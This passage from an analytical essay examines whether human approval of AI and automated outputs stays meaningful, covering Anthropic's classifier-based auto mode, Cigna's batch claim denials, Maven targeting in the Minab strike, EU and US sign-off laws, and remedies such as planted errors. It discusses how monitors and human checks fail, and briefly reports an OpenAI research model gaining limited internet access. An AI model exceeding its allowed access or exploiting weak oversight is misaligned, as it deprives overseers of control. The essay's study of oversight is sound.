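Anthropic's study of agent autonomy argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Step-by-step approval also becomes less practical as tasks get longer. Humans had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Removing approval prompts seems to increase output. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, the people using it ship about 25% more pull requests, although the keenest users may have switched first. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when it can work longer without stopping.

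The bottleneck account would predict the pressure to drop these approvals. Each prompt stops the agent until a person responds, and people rejected only 3% of prompts, so the check causes a lot of delay for each objection. Many users had already removed the check, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. For those users, auto mode makes checking stricter.

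Doctors are among those who want to keep human approval. Fortune (2026) reported their warnings that Doctronic's pilot puts patients at risk, while state officials said it would prevent lapses in medication and relieve overstretched rural doctors. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website about the OpenAI project of the same name, takes a middle position. It argues that the automated rules and tests around an agent should direct human input to where it matters most, and need not aim to eliminate it.

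Much of the disagreement is over which human reviewer to compare the automated check with. Anthropic's auto mode is clearly better than a tired user who has clicked through 50 prompts. But Anthropic says it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command, and recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. In medicine, the comparison might be with a careful physician, a hurried one, or no physician.

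Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would greatly reduce the number of prompts. In Anthropic's data on business use, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would ask for approval about four times. Spending five minutes on each request would take a person 20 minutes, compared with 25 minutes to glance at 500 prompts for three seconds each. But something has to identify the irreversible actions, and in this study an AI model did so. It is also unknown whether people would stay alert if they saw only four prompts a day.

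### When replacing a human check worked

The mammography trial is the most convincing case because it measured what the whole process missed. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists overlooked were likely to show up within two years, so Gommers and colleagues didn't need to know whether the two shared blind spots. Software companies rarely have a count of what their checks miss. Anthropic's experiment comes closest among the coding examples because it gave the person and the classifier the same commands, but its low human catch rate may not apply to people with something to lose.

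A measured miss rate is useful only if the errors in the test resemble those the author makes. This is easiest to achieve when the check works differently from the author, as a proof checker does, or at least can't read the author's justifications. OpenAI's team combined agent reviewers with fixed rules and tests, which probably catch some of what the agents overlook, but nobody outside the team can say how much without a count of the faults that reached users.

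Continued human sampling matters because a check that works today may get worse when the AI system, the users or the attackers change. Lång, the mammography trial's lead author, asks for continuous monitoring for this reason, according to ecancer. The sample can be small. Suppose an automated check takes over approval of the 120 outputs a day in the running example and misses 20% of faults. If people read ten of the passed outputs each day, they find about two faults a month. If the check begins to miss 60%, they find about five. At 12 minutes per output, this reading takes two hours a day, about a ninth of the time the three reviewers have.

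## Does requiring a human sign-off keep the review real?

If a law or company policy requires a person to approve every output, an organisation can't hand the approval to software, but it can still hurry the person. In the running example, three reviewers who must sign all 120 outputs a day have 9 minutes for each. If production doubles, they have 4.5 minutes, and at 1,080 outputs a day they have 1 minute. Every output is still signed, so the organisation still complies with the rule.

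A rule can also require a sign-off without specifying what the reviewer sees. A doctor who receives a diagnosis code without the patient's file could spend an hour on it and learn nothing more.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or score people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by recognising a face in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match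 before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this last requirement for police and border authorities.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per person. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act doesn't say so. Naito observes that such rules assume that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve, however much there is. Making reviewers aware of over-reliance may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

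As of late 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

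Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly, as a refused loan would. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. European regulators say in their guidance that a company can't avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" as a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it, so a bank employee's signature may not take a refusal outside Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

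In some US states, a health insurer can refuse to pay on medical grounds only if a clinician makes the decision. Under a California law in effect since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional, not software, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Neither law specifies how long the review should take. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

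### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many states already required a doctor's review before these laws, and one insurer's records show how little time that review could take. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a simple matching program that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had adopted more than a decade earlier. PXDX compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim didn't match, the program marked it for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

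According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. If a proper review took five minutes, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full-time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, about 3,000 per working day. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared these cases.

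Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that having doctors examine each denial would mean hiring many more of them. The nearly free sign-off also made it profitable to deny claims that were not worth the cost of a proper review. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to turn down 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Former executives said that a denial with a normal review could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, reviewing those claims properly would have cost $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save by denying them. The number of cases that need review can therefore depend on how shallow the review is, but the bottleneck account treats that number as given.

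Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was created to pay claims for routine screenings faster and was not a way to reject claims unexamined. It also said that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, in Becker's, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company "categorically" disagreed with the description.

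The figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong, and Cigna was unlikely to learn this from patients, because it expected only 5% to appeal. The patient in ProPublica's main example, himself a doctor, needed seven months and an outside reviewer to get a $350 blood test paid for.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it had broken a California requirement to examine claims individually (Associated Press, 2023). They filed a third amended complaint in June 2024, and a judge let part of the case go ahead in March 2025. The old requirement had not produced a real review, but it gave patients grounds to sue when they learned they hadn't had one.

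### Targeting in the Iran war

The US military also requires a person to approve strikes. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest targets. Pentagon officials say human commanders decide on every strike.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. On the first day, they hit a target every 86 seconds or less on average. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets and that mistakes will follow.

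The pace of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, though, because review can happen well before an attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list of fixed targets that the military had built over decades and military lawyers had examined. People would normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If that last check took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people.

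On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, and the accounts in the press disagree about the cause:

- Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school.
- Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.
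- The unreleased Pentagon review reportedly named outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision.

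Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Most of these accounts could be true at once. Military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A system that drew on those databases could recommend it, and a reviewer who checked the recommendation against the same databases would find nothing wrong. The reviewer and the system would miss the same error, as two AI models trained on the same data might. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check other sources. Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

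The military had also cut the staff who might have provided such information. In 2025 the administration ended a programme, begun in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. The civilian-harm team at the command running the war shrank from ten people to one, Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Allam links the end of the programme to a new emphasis on "lethality", so a backlog of targets awaiting review was probably not the reason. Human approval was still required after the cuts, but the approver was likely to know less.

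### Responsibility without control

Someone who signs under these conditions is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. Its examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention centred on the operators' errors even though automation had shaped what they saw and could do.

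The doctors at Cigna fit this description in part. The press named three of them and reported how many claims each had denied, although executives had designed the system and the scorecard. But the doctors were highly trained professionals who could have asked to see a file, so they weren't powerless.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies and finds that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the research mostly suggests people can't do. Green argues that the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because an official's involvement makes the algorithms seem safe and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility to that official. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the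 proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

Whether Green's first criticism holds depends on the kind of oversight. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers at screening than pairs of radiologists working without it, and no more cancers appeared afterwards in the AI group than in the other. That result supports Green's remedy because the trial tested the whole process, and few mandates require such a test.

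Supporters of sign-off can reply that, besides catching individual errors, it makes a named person answerable for the decision. A patient can ask that person for reasons, and a court can question them. The denial letter in ProPublica's example carried a doctor's signature, which helped reporters connect one patient's bill with the doctor's 121,000 denials. Without a required signature, responsibility might have been harder to trace.

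A person whose approval is required can also refuse it, which matters most when a system fails badly. Suppose the three reviewers only have time to read 12 of the day's 120 outputs, but catch 80% of the faults in those. At the usual fault rate of 5%, they find about one fault every two days. If a bad update raises the rate to 30%, they find about three a day, which should be enough to make them stop the system. Reviewers who miss most individual errors can therefore still detect a general failure, but only if they read some of the outputs, which nobody could do at Cigna's pace.

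The accountability argument is weaker. A signature helps a court only if the signer could have known better. Otherwise, it identifies the wrong person as responsible. Naito adds that a person who approves because an unverified AI checker did so "certifies what has not been reviewed". Naito also argues that nominal review is not acceptable even once AI makes fewer errors than people, because the number of serious failures also depends on volume. If the fault rate halves from 5% to 2.5% while output triples from 120 to 360 a day, faulty outputs rise from six to nine a day.

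### When incidents make review stricter

Managers can also come under pressure to require more review, because an outage or a death makes an error as visible to them as delay usually is. In Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold model, a manager who comes to believe that an error does four times as much harm should lower the risk threshold for review to a quarter of its former level, for example from 20% to 5%.

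In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

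Amazon denies much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says reports of new approval requirements are false. It attributes the scale of the damage to systems that let one engineer's mistake spread too far, a problem that calls for better containment more than another sign-off.

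The disagreement over the sign-off rule is unresolved, but other companies have adopted such rules, including the employer of the junior engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed. A sign-off rule can itself lead to review in name only if reviewers get no extra time. Suppose junior and mid-level engineers submit 72 changes a day, and three senior engineers can each spare two hours a day to review them. That allows five minutes per change. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, the senior engineers can either review 30 changes properly or sign all 72 in a hurry.

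After Minab, the US military changed what its reviewers see. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and analysts get more information from public sources. The military also strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. These changes address the likely problem more directly than a second signature would. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, and some defence officials worry that old information could cause a similar strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) calls for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, so that the response wouldn't depend on the commanders involved.

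OpenAI tightened review of its AI models during 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that an upcoming model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Under the new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release.

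A review of whole models is easier to keep thorough than a review of every output, because there are far fewer models. Spending 200 hours on each of ten models a year would take 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. Reading 120 outputs each working day, at 12 minutes each, takes about 6,000 hours a year. But the pressure on each decision about a model is much greater, because holding back a leading model for a week could cost OpenAI far more than holding back any single output.

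It is unclear how long stricter review lasts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people took extra care after a visible failure, but that care seemed to vanish after one correct task. A written rule lasts longer, but the time people spend complying with it may fall just as quickly.

### Keeping a sign-off from becoming a formality

A regulator or a company that wants real review can fix the time it gets or measure what it catches. The table applies four remedies to the running example:

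| Remedy | Effect with three reviewers and 120 outputs a day | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 12 minutes per output | 90 approved, 30 wait | A file can be open without anyone reading it |
| Cap of 30 outputs per reviewer a day | 90 approved, 30 wait | Reviewers can rush through their 30 |
| Nine planted errors a day | Measures the catch rate, but uses a tenth of review time | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |
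| Published override rate | About 4% with 12-minute checks, 3% with 9-minute checks, zero if nobody reads | A better AI system also lowers the rate |

The first two bring back the queue that hurried review had hidden. Managers then have to hire a fourth reviewer, produce less or argue openly for a shorter check. At Cigna, a minimum of even one minute per denial would have raised the total review time for 300,000 denials from 100 hours to 5,000. A fixed time is also only as reliable as the estimate it is based on, as the patent office's decades-old schedule of hours shows.

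US law already caps the workload of one group of reviewers. Laboratory workers who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer may look at no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, which allows about five minutes per slide. Congress tightened the rules in 1988, after newspapers reported on laboratories that paid screeners by the slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the slides judged normal. But a slide can count as half if software selects the parts a person views, so the cap can rise to 200 a day. That may be reasonable if the software is good, but it means whoever defines a unit of work can loosen the cap without changing the official limit.

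Planted errors come closest to measuring whether reviewers are really checking. Airport security uses software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. In the running example, nine planted errors a day add up to 189 a month. If reviewers catch 60% of them, the true catch rate is probably within seven percentage points of that. For a single reviewer who sees a third of the planted errors, the margin is about 12 points, so a monthly score is too imprecise to rank individuals.

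An override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, takes almost no effort to collect. It can also show a difference that a count of caught faults misses. The three reviewers catch 3.6 faults a day with either length of check, but their override rate is lower with the shorter one. However, a low rate could mean either a good AI system or an inattentive reviewer. A regulator that judged companies on the rate alone might also encourage reviewers to reject sound work to look independent. If the override rate falls while reviewers still catch most planted errors, the AI system has probably improved, but if they also catch fewer planted errors, they have probably stopped reading.

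A company that bears only part of the loss from its errors has little reason to adopt these measures or publish the results, so regulators would probably have to require them. Regulators could also limit how much needs a signature. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health requires a physician to approve every prescription for only the first 100 patients, few enough for someone to read each prescription properly.
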